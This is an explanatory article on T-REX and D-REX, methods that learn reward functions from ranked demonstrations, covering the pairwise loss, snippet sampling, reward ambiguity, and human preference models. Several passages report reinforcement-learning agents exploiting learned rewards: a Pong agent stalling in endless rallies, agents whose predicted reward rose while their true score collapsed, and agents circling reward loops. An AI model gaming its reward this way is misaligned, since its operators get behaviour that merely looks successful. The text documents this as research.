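# Learning Reward Functions from Ranked Demonstrations: T-REX and D-REX

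## The problem: learning a goal from imperfect attempts

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) and Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) are machine learning methods for inferring the goal of a task from imperfect attempts by a person or program. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which takes attempts ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to give the better attempt in each pair a higher total score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent to maximise those scores, and the agent often outperforms the best attempt in the set. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which trains a copy of the demonstrator and makes it act at random more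 and more often, on the assumption that more randomness means worse performance. D-REX ranks the copy's attempts by their amount of randomness and uses that ranking for T-REX, so nobody has to rank anything by hand.

T-REX and D-REX address an old problem. People can often do a task, or at least recognise when it has gone well, without being able to write a formula for how well it was done. The standard example is driving, which *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) discusses. A driver trades off speed against following distance, distance from pedestrians, a mild preference for the middle lane and other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could state how much weight each factor should get.

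### A novice plays Breakout

Suppose a novice plays Breakout on an Atari 2600. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top, and has five lives to destroy the wall. A good player breaks a hole through one side, after which the ball bounces around behind the wall and clears bricks by itself.

The *state* of the game is everything that determines what can happen next: where the ball is and which way it is moving, the position of the paddle, which bricks remain, how many lives are left. An *observation* is what the player receives. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built to turn Atari games into research problems, the console's entire working memory is 128 bytes, and an observation is by default a single screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. One screen shows where the ball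 is but not its direction, so researchers usually feed their networks four consecutive frames at once. (Papers on the subject tend to write "state" in their equations even where the network's input is really this stack of frames.)

At each step of Breakout, the player picks one of four *actions*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A full game produces a *trajectory*, which is the sequence of states or observations in that game. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a learner receives as an example.

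A *reward function* $R(s)$ attaches a number to each state saying how good it is. The Arcade Learning Environment normally takes the reward to be the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the expected return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a brick broken a hundred steps from now is worth a bit over a third of a brick broken now.

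*Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. Both the T-REX and D-REX papers use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between collecting data with the current policy and making several passes over that data to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Because these updates can be destructively large, PPO clips its objective so that a large change to the policy in one update doesn't increase the objective further.

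All of this assumes that somebody has supplied $R$, but T-REX and D-REX are for cases where nobody has. The experimenters do have a *true reward*, such as the game score, but they hide it from the learner and use it to judge the result. If the novice's three games scored 4, 11 and 30 points, a policy that averages 20 has beaten the novice's average of 15, and a policy that averages 40 has beaten every game the novice played. Brown and colleagues define both kinds of success in the D-REX paper, and the second, beating the best demonstration, is harder and more interesting.

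### Why copying stops at the demonstrator

The simplest way to learn from the novice is *behavioural cloning*. It treats every state in the demonstrations as a question and the novice's action there as the correct answer, and fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\theta_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_\theta \prod_{(s,a)} \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

This expression doesn't include the score. If the novice reliably reacts too late when the ball comes down on the left, then reacting too late is the correct answer. A perfect copy gets the novice's score, and real copies often do worse, because a small error takes the game into positions the novice never reached, where the data contain no examples to copy. Copies rarely beat the novice, though one can come out slightly ahead by smoothing away some of the novice's random slips. In the T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues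 tested a version of cloning that works without recorded actions, and it scored below the demonstrator's average on all eight Atari games.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) seems to offer a solution. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as finding the reward function that a given behaviour optimises. If a learner can recover what the novice was *trying* to do, PPO can use that reward to train a policy with faster reactions and far more practice than the novice.

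The trouble lies in how IRL picks the reward. Abbeel and Ng's version makes this easy to see. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights. For Breakout the features might be the number of bricks gone and whether the ball is in play. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the policy's *feature counts*, the expected discounted total of each feature. Then the expected return is just $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Now find any policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature counts lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. Since the weights have length at most 1,

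$$\left| w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E \right| \le \lVert w^* \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

This result guarantees performance close to the demonstrator's without anyone learning $w^*$. But it bounds the absolute difference in performance, so a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature counts can be at most $\varepsilon$ better than the demonstrator, as well as at most $\varepsilon$ worse. That is desirable when the demonstrator is an expert, but it keeps the policy near novice level when the demonstrator is a novice.

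Later methods loosened the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. Maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL model the demonstrator as choosing actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, so mistakes are less likely the more return they lose. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, point out that a policy trained on the resulting reward can therefore do better than the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues argue in the T-REX paper, however, that although these methods tolerate occasional mistakes, they still look for a reward under which the demonstrations are near-optimal, which ties the result to the demonstrator's level of performance.

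These positions are compatible. The exponential model treats mistakes as noise around a good policy, but a novice's mistakes are mostly systematic. If a Breakout player never tries to break through the side of the wall, the model counts that as evidence that the player doesn't want to. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) report an example in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They added automatic labels saying that the human demonstration was better than the agent's early play. This helped or made little difference on most games, but it hurt on Breakout, which they attributed to the human demonstrators not having tunnelled behind the wall.

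### The reward that is zero everywhere

A more basic problem is that a reward can make the demonstrations optimal without containing any information about Breakout. Let $R(s) = 0$ for every state $s$. Then every policy has an expected return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the novice's.

Ng and Russell knew that many rewards fit the observed policy, and proposed choosing one that separates it as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This heuristic is sensible, but it may not pick the true reward. More demonstrations do not remove the ambiguity, because even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

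A ranking changes the situation at once. Suppose the learner also hears that the novice's game B was better than game A, and requires the learned reward $\hat R$ to respect this:

$$\sum_{s \in A} \hat R(s) < \sum_{s \in B} \hat R(s).$$

A single strict ranking rules out the all-zero reward, because satisfying the ranking would require $0 < 0$. It also rules out any other constant reward if the two trajectories are equally long. If their lengths differ, a constant positive reward can still satisfy the ranking, because it gives the longer game a higher return, and in Breakout the longer game is usually the better one. T-REX mostly trains on equal-length snippets cut from the trajectories, and a constant reward always gives both snippets in such a pair the same return.

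A single ranked pair still leaves many possible rewards. A reward for bricks destroyed would put B above A, but so might a reward for the number of times the ball touches the paddle. Having many pairs narrows the possibilities, and the twelve demonstrations per game in the main Atari experiments give 66 of them. Brown and colleagues think these constraints probably explain why the learned reward can score play that is better than anything in its training data, but they did not isolate this effect experimentally.

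In the wording of the T-REX paper, standard IRL looks for a reward that *justifies* the demonstrations, whereas T-REX looks for one that *explains* their ranking. T-REX treats the best demonstration as just the highest-ranked data point, so if the learned reward rises with the number of bricks cleared across the novice's games, it can keep rising past the novice's best. On Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32, and the T-REX agent from the best of three training runs averaged 221.3. This was a favourable case, because the "novice" was a partly trained PPO agent and its games were ranked by their true scores. The method's weakness is that it extrapolates a trend, which may be the wrong one.

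### Two test beds, one with images

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games and on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah is a flat runner with a front and a back leg, and Ant has four legs. Each robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling over.

Only the Atari experiments involve learning from images. A MuJoCo robot's observation is a short list of numbers. For Hopper, these are the positions and velocities of its body parts, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. In the versions that *NS-Gym* (2025) describes, the list has 11 entries for Hopper, 17 for HalfCheetah and 105 for Ant. A network learning from such a list that moving forward is good receives the relevant velocities directly. The usual Atari input is four stacked frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. This gives 28,224 numbers, none of which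 represents an object, such as a brick, on its own.

The IRL methods of the time could not close that gap. Tucker and colleagues adapted adversarial IRL, then the leading approach on simulated robots, to images. The method alternates between training a network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's and training the agent with that network as its reward. Their baseline never beat random play on any Atari game they tried. With more data for the discriminating network, a steadier reward scale and a compressed version of the screen, they got near-expert results on Catcher, a very simple game with a paddle and falling blocks. On the Atari racing game Enduro, the improved agent learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and it scored some points, while the expert scored over 400. The demonstrations in these tests came from an expert PPO agent, so poor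 examples cannot explain the weak results.

### Learning from comparisons before 2019

Learning from rankings also predates T-REX. Preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a person compares behaviours instead of scoring or demonstrating them, goes back at least to work by Akrour and colleagues in 2011. Those early systems generally assumed a reward that was linear in hand-written features, and worked on small problems. Syed and Schapire had also proved in 2008 that a learner can beat its demonstrator if it knows beforehand which features are good and which are bad, and a ranking is a natural source of that knowledge.

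*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended learning from comparisons to deep networks. A person watched two snippets of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The system then fitted a reward network to these choices with the same kind of pairwise loss that T-REX later used. With 700 human comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots. On Atari, it used 5,500 comparisons and the results were more mixed. The person kept comparing snippets throughout training, and so could mark down new bad habits as they appeared.

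Ibarz and colleagues combined this with demonstrations on nine Atari games, using up to 6,800 labels per game, most of them simulated from the hidden game score instead of given by a person. Their agents beat pure imitation on most games but surpassed the human demonstrator on only two, Pong and Enduro. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the training objective, which kept a term favoring the demonstrator's actions.

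T-REX removes the person from the training loop. All its rankings exist before the agent takes a single step, and the reward network stays fixed from then on. This takes much less human effort, but the earlier papers had warned against it. When Christiano and colleagues used comparisons collected only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The nearly random early play may have taught the network too little, but demonstrations of varied quality would not necessarily fix the problem. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward networks taken from successful runs and trained new agents on them, and on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed.

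## From a ranking to a reward function

T-REX learns a reward function from a ranking by treating the task as classification. A neural network assigns a reward to every state in two trajectories, adds up the rewards for each, and predicts that the trajectory with the higher total ranks higher. If its predictions are correct, the per-state rewards are the learned reward. Brown and colleagues point out that this step requires only the recorded trajectories and their order, not access to the game itself.

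### The loss and its gradient

Write $\hat r_\theta(s)$ for the reward that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to state $s$. The predicted return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the plain sum

$$\hat J_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r_\theta(s).$$

If $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, written $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$, then $\tau_j$ should get the higher predicted return. Gradient descent can't work with that condition directly, because a small change in $\theta$ usually leaves the order of two returns exactly as it was. T-REX therefore converts the two returns into a probability:

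$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp \hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat J_\theta(\tau_i) + \exp \hat J_\theta(\tau_j)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\hat J_\theta(\tau_j) - \hat J_\theta(\tau_i)\right]\right)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. Here too, the probability depends only on the gap between the two returns. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

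The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct order, summed over all the ranked pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P_{ij}.$$

A pair costs 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the two returns are equal, almost nothing when the network is confidently right, and roughly the size of the gap when it is confidently wrong. Differentiating gives

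$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} (1 - P_{ij}) \left[\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(s)\right].$$

A step of gradient descent pushes the reward up for every state in the better trajectory and down for every state in the worse one. The push is scaled by $1 - P_{ij}$, the probability that the network assigns to the wrong order, so pairs that it already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect.

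Training on this formula raises the reward of every state in the better trajectory equally, including states that had nothing to do with why it was better. It lowers the reward of every state in the worse trajectory by the same amount, so the changes cancel for a state that occurs in both. Over many pairs, the only features that gain or lose reward are those that appear more often on one side of the comparison than on the other.

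### Three trajectories by hand

Suppose a walking robot makes three attempts of equal length, and someone ranks them from A (worst) to C (best). To keep the arithmetic short, we make the reward linear in two counts, so an attempt's return is $w_1 \times \text{progress} + w_2 \times \text{falls}$. The learner starts with both weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 0.1.

| Attempt | Progress | Falls | Return before | Return after one step |
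| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (worst) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C (best) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Unseen attempt | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

With zero weights, each of the three pairs has probability one half, and the loss is 3 × 0.693 = 2.079. When the reward is linear, the gradient of a return is the attempt's counts, so each pair contributes half the difference between its two rows. These differences are (2, −1) for B over A, (3, −2) for C over A and (1, −1) for C over B. They add up to (6, −4), half of that is (3, −2), and the step gives weights of (0.3, −0.2). The learner got the signs of these weights, positive for progress and negative for falling, from the ranking.

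The loss is now 0.371 + 0.241 + 0.474 = 1.086. An unseen attempt with 9 units of progress and no falls scores 2.7, more than twice the return of the best demonstration. This is a simple case of extrapolation, because the function was fitted to attempts with only 2 to 5 units of progress. A linear function has to keep rising beyond that range, but a neural network doesn't, so Brown and colleagues had to check by experiment whether theirs did.

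The three attempts are already in the right order after this one step, but training would continue. Each time both weights double, every gap doubles and the loss falls further. When a reward function can reproduce the whole ranking, the loss has no minimum. The size of the weights then depends on how long training runs, so the scale of the learned reward has no meaning.

The ranking doesn't settle the direction of the weights either, since each ranked pair rules out only half of the possible directions. Weights of (0.3, 0), which ignore falls, and weights of (0, −0.2), which ignore progress, both rank the attempts correctly. In these demonstrations, the robot that went further also fell less, so the ranking doesn't show how much each one matters. The weights from the gradient step give a reckless attempt with 9 units of progress and 6 falls a score of 1.5, above every demonstration, while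 the weights that count only falls put it below all of them.

### From a few dozen pairs to thousands of snippets

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very few for training a deep network, so T-REX gets more pairs by cutting the trajectories into snippets. It picks two trajectories at random, cuts a snippet of the same length from each, and adds up the predicted rewards within each snippet. It labels the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one. Brown and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets for the MuJoCo robots, and on 6,000 pairs of snippets with 50 to 100 observations each for Atari.

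A MuJoCo trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 951 different snippets of 50 steps, so two trajectories yield about 900,000 snippet pairs, and twelve yield nearly 60 million. These pairs contain less information than their number suggests, because the snippets overlap heavily and every label comes from one ordering of twelve items. But snippets do help assign credit more precisely, since each comparison spreads it over fifty states instead of a thousand.

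Many labels are wrong as a result. A good game of Breakout contains stretches in which the ball bounces without hitting any bricks, and a bad game can contain a lucky run. If T-REX draws those two stretches, it still labels the dull one as better. In the robot example, a snippet containing C's only fall would outrank a snippet in which A walked without trouble.

Training still works despite wrong labels because minimizing cross-entropy pushes the network's predicted probabilities towards the label frequencies. Suppose that among snippet pairs of a certain kind, 70% of the labels favour the snippet with more bricks gone. The loss is then lowest when the network predicts 0.7, which corresponds to a gap in predicted return of about 0.85. The network ranks these pairs correctly as long as most of their labels are correct. The wrong labels also help by stopping the weights from growing forever.

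On Atari, Brown and colleagues reduced the errors by restricting when the snippets start. They first drew a snippet from the worse trajectory, starting at time $t_i$, then one from the better trajectory, starting at time $t_j \ge t_i$. They found that this worked better than drawing both at random, and offer two likely reasons. The rule excludes comparisons between a late part of a bad game and an early part of a good one, where the bad game may be further along. It also encourages a reward that increases as the player progresses.

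That second effect amounts to a fairly strong assumption about the task. If both starting times are drawn uniformly and the games are equally long, the worse snippet starts on average halfway through and the better one three quarters of the way through. The learned reward will then tend to favour anything that grows with elapsed time, whether or not it has to do with playing well. This is harmless in Breakout, where the wall only gets smaller. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the poor demonstrations, but the timing rule also favours long games and may have contributed.

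On the racing game Enduro, agents trained on a reward learned from snippets scored no points. For that game, Brown and colleagues instead made 2,000 training pairs from whole trajectories, dropping up to five frames from the start of each and then keeping only one frame in every three to six.

### What the comparisons leave open

If two snippets each have $L$ states, adding a constant $c$ to the learned reward of every state raises both returns by $cL$. Every probability therefore stays the same, and so does the loss.

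If every episode lasts the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best. If an episode can end early, a constant rewards the agent for prolonging it when positive and penalizes the agent when negative. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to go straight there. Adding 2 to every reward means the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between equally long snippets can't distinguish the two tasks.

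Atari games end when the player runs out of lives, so adding a positive constant $c$ to T-REX's learned reward at every step favors staying alive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is worth up to $100c$ to an agent that survives, which can easily outweigh the differences that the network learned. On Atari, Brown and colleagues pass the learned reward through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, before the agent sees it. Every step then gives a positive reward, so the agent has a reason to survive that comes from the sigmoid rather than the ranking. Surviving usually helps in these games, but in a task where the aim is to finish quickly, the sigmoid could teach an agent to delay finishing.

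Knox and colleagues describe a partial remedy. They let a snippet run past the end of the episode and fill the remaining steps with dummy states whose reward is fixed at zero. A snippet with two real steps and one dummy step then contains the constant twice, while a snippet with three real steps contains it three times, so the constant no longer cancels when the two are compared. For their experiments, they collected an extra batch of comparisons that included such padded snippets. Without that batch, the policy they got from the summed-reward loss was worse than moving at random.

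A ranking also doesn't specify *how much* better one trajectory is than another. Knox and colleagues use a gamble to show why this can matter. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one with equal chances of a loss of 10 and a win. The agent should gamble if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. The outcomes have the same order in both cases, win above safe above loss, so even a perfectly reliable ranking of them isn't enough to determine whether the agent should gamble.

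Unreliable labels can help because the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart two trajectories are in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge picks the better trajectory only slightly more often than the worse one when the two are close, and nearly always when they are far apart. T-REX's main experiments have no such mistakes at the level of whole trajectories, because the ranking comes from the true scores, so a one-point lead produces the same label as a thousand-point lead. The wrong snippet labels restore some of this information, since two games of similar quality will have more stretches that contradict their ranking.

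### Do people judge by summed reward?

The Bradley-Terry model, as T-REX uses it, also assumes that a judge's odds of preferring a trajectory depend only on the rewards along it. Knox and colleagues think this is wrong for short snippets. In the earlier grid with the goal, a snippet that goes two steps towards the goal and one that goes two steps away from it both have a summed reward of −2. The model therefore predicts that the judge is equally likely to prefer either, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

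They propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount of return that a snippet throws away compared with acting optimally. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_{s \in \tau} r(s) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return achievable from state $s$ onwards. Walking towards the goal has a regret of 0. Walking away has a regret of 4, two points for the wasted steps and two more for the steps back.

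To test this, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small penalties and bonuses along the way. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted the choices, using the same cross-entropy as above. The loss per comparison was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model, and 0.57 for the regret model.

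Neither model predicts people's choices very well. A loss of 0.62 means that the model gave the actual choice a probability of about 54% on a typical comparison, and a loss of 0.57 means about 56%. A more flexible model, which could weight the start of the snippet, the rewards along it and its end separately, reached a loss of 0.55. With the weight on the summed reward set to 1, its weight on the value of the final state was 0.94 and its weight on the value of the starting state was −0.53. So people cared almost as much about where a snippet left the van as about the reward it earned on the way, and they adjusted for its starting position about half as much as the regret model predicts.

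The choice of model also affected the learned rewards. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random delivery grids and learned rewards with each model from artificial comparisons that fitted it perfectly. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour on 83 grids and the summed-reward model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the regret model did so on 96 and the summed-reward model on 91. On the human data, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour when the training sets were large, but the regret model did so more often when they were small.

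It is less clear how much of this applies to T-REX, because nobody judges its snippets directly. Whole attempts are ranked by people or by score, and the snippets inherit the ranking. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when actions have predictable results and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The starting values are then equal and the final values are zero, so the comparison depends only on the summed rewards. A ranking of complete Atari games comes close to this case.

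The problem returns when T-REX splits the games into snippets. The loss is low when the rewards summed over a snippet predict the quality of the whole game, and the true reward may not be the best predictor. A screen with most of the bricks gone is strong evidence of a good game, so a network can give every such frame a high reward, even though the game awards points only when a brick breaks. That network has learned something closer to the value of a position than to the reward for reaching it.

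A follow-up looked at what happens when people do judge by regret and the learner assumes summed reward anyway. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that the loss then recovers the *optimal advantage*, which is how much return an action loses compared with the best action in that state. This turns out to be a perfectly usable reward. The best action always has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so an agent that maximises it behaves optimally, and it learns faster than on the true reward because each mistake costs it points immediately. The authors suggest that this is why the summed-reward loss works so well in practice despite describing people badly. (T-REX's network scores states and not actions, so it could only approximate an advantage, from what consecutive frames reveal about the last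 move.)

The argument holds for an exact advantage, but a learned one has errors. If the errors give some loop of states a positive total advantage, an agent can circle in it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when it shouldn't. In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Padding with zero-reward states reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The constant shift exposes the same weakness, which suggests that early endings are a bigger concern than the choice between regret and summed reward.

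Researchers can also change the judges instead of the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to calculate either summed reward or regret in the delivery game, and both groups then followed the model they had learned more closely than untrained people did. In a new game, only the training on summed reward still had this effect, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out. Despite their closer agreement with the model, people trained on summed reward gave comparisons in the original game that produced comparatively poor reward functions under the summed-reward loss. The researchers still see a case for that loss because it is simpler, whereas a learner that assumes regret has to estimate optimal behaviour again each time its reward function changes.

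A different objection concerns similar trajectories. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) examines the general form of the exponential model, in which a person chooses among many trajectories with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{reward})$. Suppose two equally good routes pass an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand route cuts the predicted probability of going left from a half to a quarter, although the real choice has hardly changed. In an online study, 47.5% of participants went left when there was one good route on each side. With three routes on the right, 41% went left, while the exponential model predicted 23%.

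Their alternative, LESS, divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by a measure of crowding, which is the sum of the trajectory's similarities to every available option, including itself. The data were consistent with its prediction of 47.5%, though only 37 people saw the version with the extra routes.

This is a serious objection to maximum-entropy IRL, which treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, but it does not apply to a comparison between two. If A and B are the only options, the crowding of A is its similarity to itself plus its similarity to B, and the crowding of B is the same number. The divisors therefore cancel, and LESS reduces to Bradley-Terry. Near-copies can still distort T-REX, because ten almost identical bad games in the training set produce ten times as many pairs as one.

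### Comparing ranks instead of returns

Bradley-Terry is not the only way to fit a reward to an ordering. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose a method called R4 that learns from ratings, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", numbered from 0 upwards. At each training step, R4 draws one trajectory from each of the $n$ rating classes, computes their predicted returns, and sorts them. The loss is the average squared difference between each trajectory's position in that order and its rating. If $p_k$ is the position of the trajectory drawn from class $k$, counting from 0 for the lowest return, the loss is

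$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R4}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (p_k - k)^2.$$

The three robot attempts had ratings of 0, 1 and 2. After the single gradient step, their returns were 0, 0.8 and 1.3, which puts them in positions 0, 1 and 2, so the R4 loss is exactly zero. The Bradley-Terry loss was still 1.086 at that point, and reducing it further would have kept widening the gaps between the returns. Swapping B and C would raise the R4 loss to 0.67, and swapping A and C would raise it to 2.67. The R4 loss depends on how far each trajectory is out of place, not on the size of the gaps in return.

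Exact positions in a ranking change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. R4 instead uses a *soft* ranking, a smoothed version of sorting that produces fractional positions. In the R4 paper's example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have exact positions 1, 0 and 2 and soft positions 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that order the trajectories as the ratings do. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the network can represent the true reward, and that the soft positions equal the exact ones. A second theorem relaxes the last assumption, allowing each soft position to be off by less than $(\sqrt{2n} - 2)/(n - 2)$, which is about 0.45 for three classes. The soft positions in the illustration are off by up to 0.7, so the guarantee would not cover them. With weaker smoothing, though, the sorting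 procedure returned the exact positions in the published examples.

The theorem distinguishes R4 from RbRL, an earlier method for ratings, but not from T-REX. RbRL pulls the returns of all trajectories in a class towards the middle of that class and can therefore exclude the true reward. T-REX's Bradley-Terry loss doesn't do this. Each wrongly ordered pair adds at least 0.693 to the loss, so any reward function with a total loss below 0.693 orders every pair correctly. Conversely, any reward function that orders every pair correctly gets below 0.693 once its scale is large enough. R4's loss and the Bradley-Terry loss therefore leave the same set of candidates, and neither identifies the true reward among them.

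If ratings contain errors, the R4 loss is lowest when each trajectory's position matches its average rating. Occasional errors are therefore harmless unless they give a worse trajectory a higher average than a better one. T-REX can tolerate wrong snippet labels for a similar reason.

In experiments with simulated ratings on three control tasks, agents trained on R4's rewards learned significantly faster or ended with higher returns than agents trained on RbRL's. Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 on six tasks in which feedback arrived during training, against RbRL and three methods that learn from pairwise preferences. R4 ended significantly higher than all of them on four tasks. The comparison was generous to the pairwise methods in one way, since a pair of clips counted as a single piece of feedback, just like one rated clip. But R4 also had its own schedule for requesting feedback and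 its own way of choosing clips, so the loss may not account for the whole difference. (Without those additions, R4 did about as well on two of the three tasks where the authors checked.)

They also ran a small study in which eight people each rated clips of one or two simulated robots on a scale of their own choosing. Some used four classes and others as many as twelve, and they often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true return. From 100 ratings per person, R4 produced Hopper agents with an average return of 1,410, against 724 for RbRL. These results show that R4 makes better use of ratings than RbRL does. The study did not test T-REX, so it does not show whether R4 would beat the Bradley-Terry loss on a fixed set of ranked demonstrations.

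## Reading reward from screen images

The pairwise loss works with any function that turns a state into a number. For Atari games, the function takes screen images as input, without labels showing which pixels are bricks and which are the ball.

### From pixels to one number

The network used by Brown and colleagues takes a Breakout observation as the usual stack of four 84 by 84 greyscale frames, with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1. The first layer has 16 filters, each with a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each of the four frames. Each filter slides across the image three pixels at a time. At every position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. One filter might give a large value at a horizontal edge, and another where something bright has moved upwards between frames. A leaky ReLU then leaves positive sums unchanged and moves negative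 ones closer to zero.

Each of the next three layers processes the previous layer's output in the same way. The sizes below assume that filters never extend past the edge of the image.

| Step | Filter size | Step between positions | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | | | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| First convolutional layer | 7 × 7 | 3 | 26 × 26 × 16 |
| Second | 5 × 5 | 2 | 11 × 11 × 16 |
| Third | 3 × 3 | 1 | 9 × 9 × 16 |
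| Fourth | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 × 16 |
| Fully connected layer | | | 64 |
| Reward | | | 1 |

The fourth layer outputs 784 numbers, each of which depends on a region 43 pixels wide, about half the screen's width. The 64-unit layer combines all of them, so it can relate a paddle at the bottom to bricks at the top. The whole network has about 64,500 parameters. Christiano and colleagues used almost the same design, with the same filter sizes and 64-unit layer.

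Because the stack shows motion, the network can tell a rising ball from a falling one and detect that a brick has just vanished. A stack covers about a quarter of a second at the 15 frames per second that Christiano and colleagues kept. Earlier events affect the reward only if their effects are still visible on the screen.

The network doesn't need the player's actions, since moving the joystick earns nothing in itself and its consequences appear in the following frames. A demonstration can therefore be just a video. Ibarz and colleagues also left actions out of their reward network, though they needed the demonstrator's actions to train the policy. A reward network that takes no actions as input can't penalise anything that isn't visible in the frames, such as the torque at a robot's joints. For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues added the usual torque penalty to the learned reward by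 hand.

### Hiding the score

An Atari screen shows the score, which is what the network is supposed to infer. Brown and colleagues worried that the network would learn something like counting the digits in the score, so they covered the score and the number of remaining lives in all eight games.

Some games needed more of the screen masked. The mask also covered the sector number and the count of enemy ships left in Beam Rider, the oxygen meter and the number of divers found in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero. In Enduro, it covered the bottom half of the dashboard to hide the car's position in the race.

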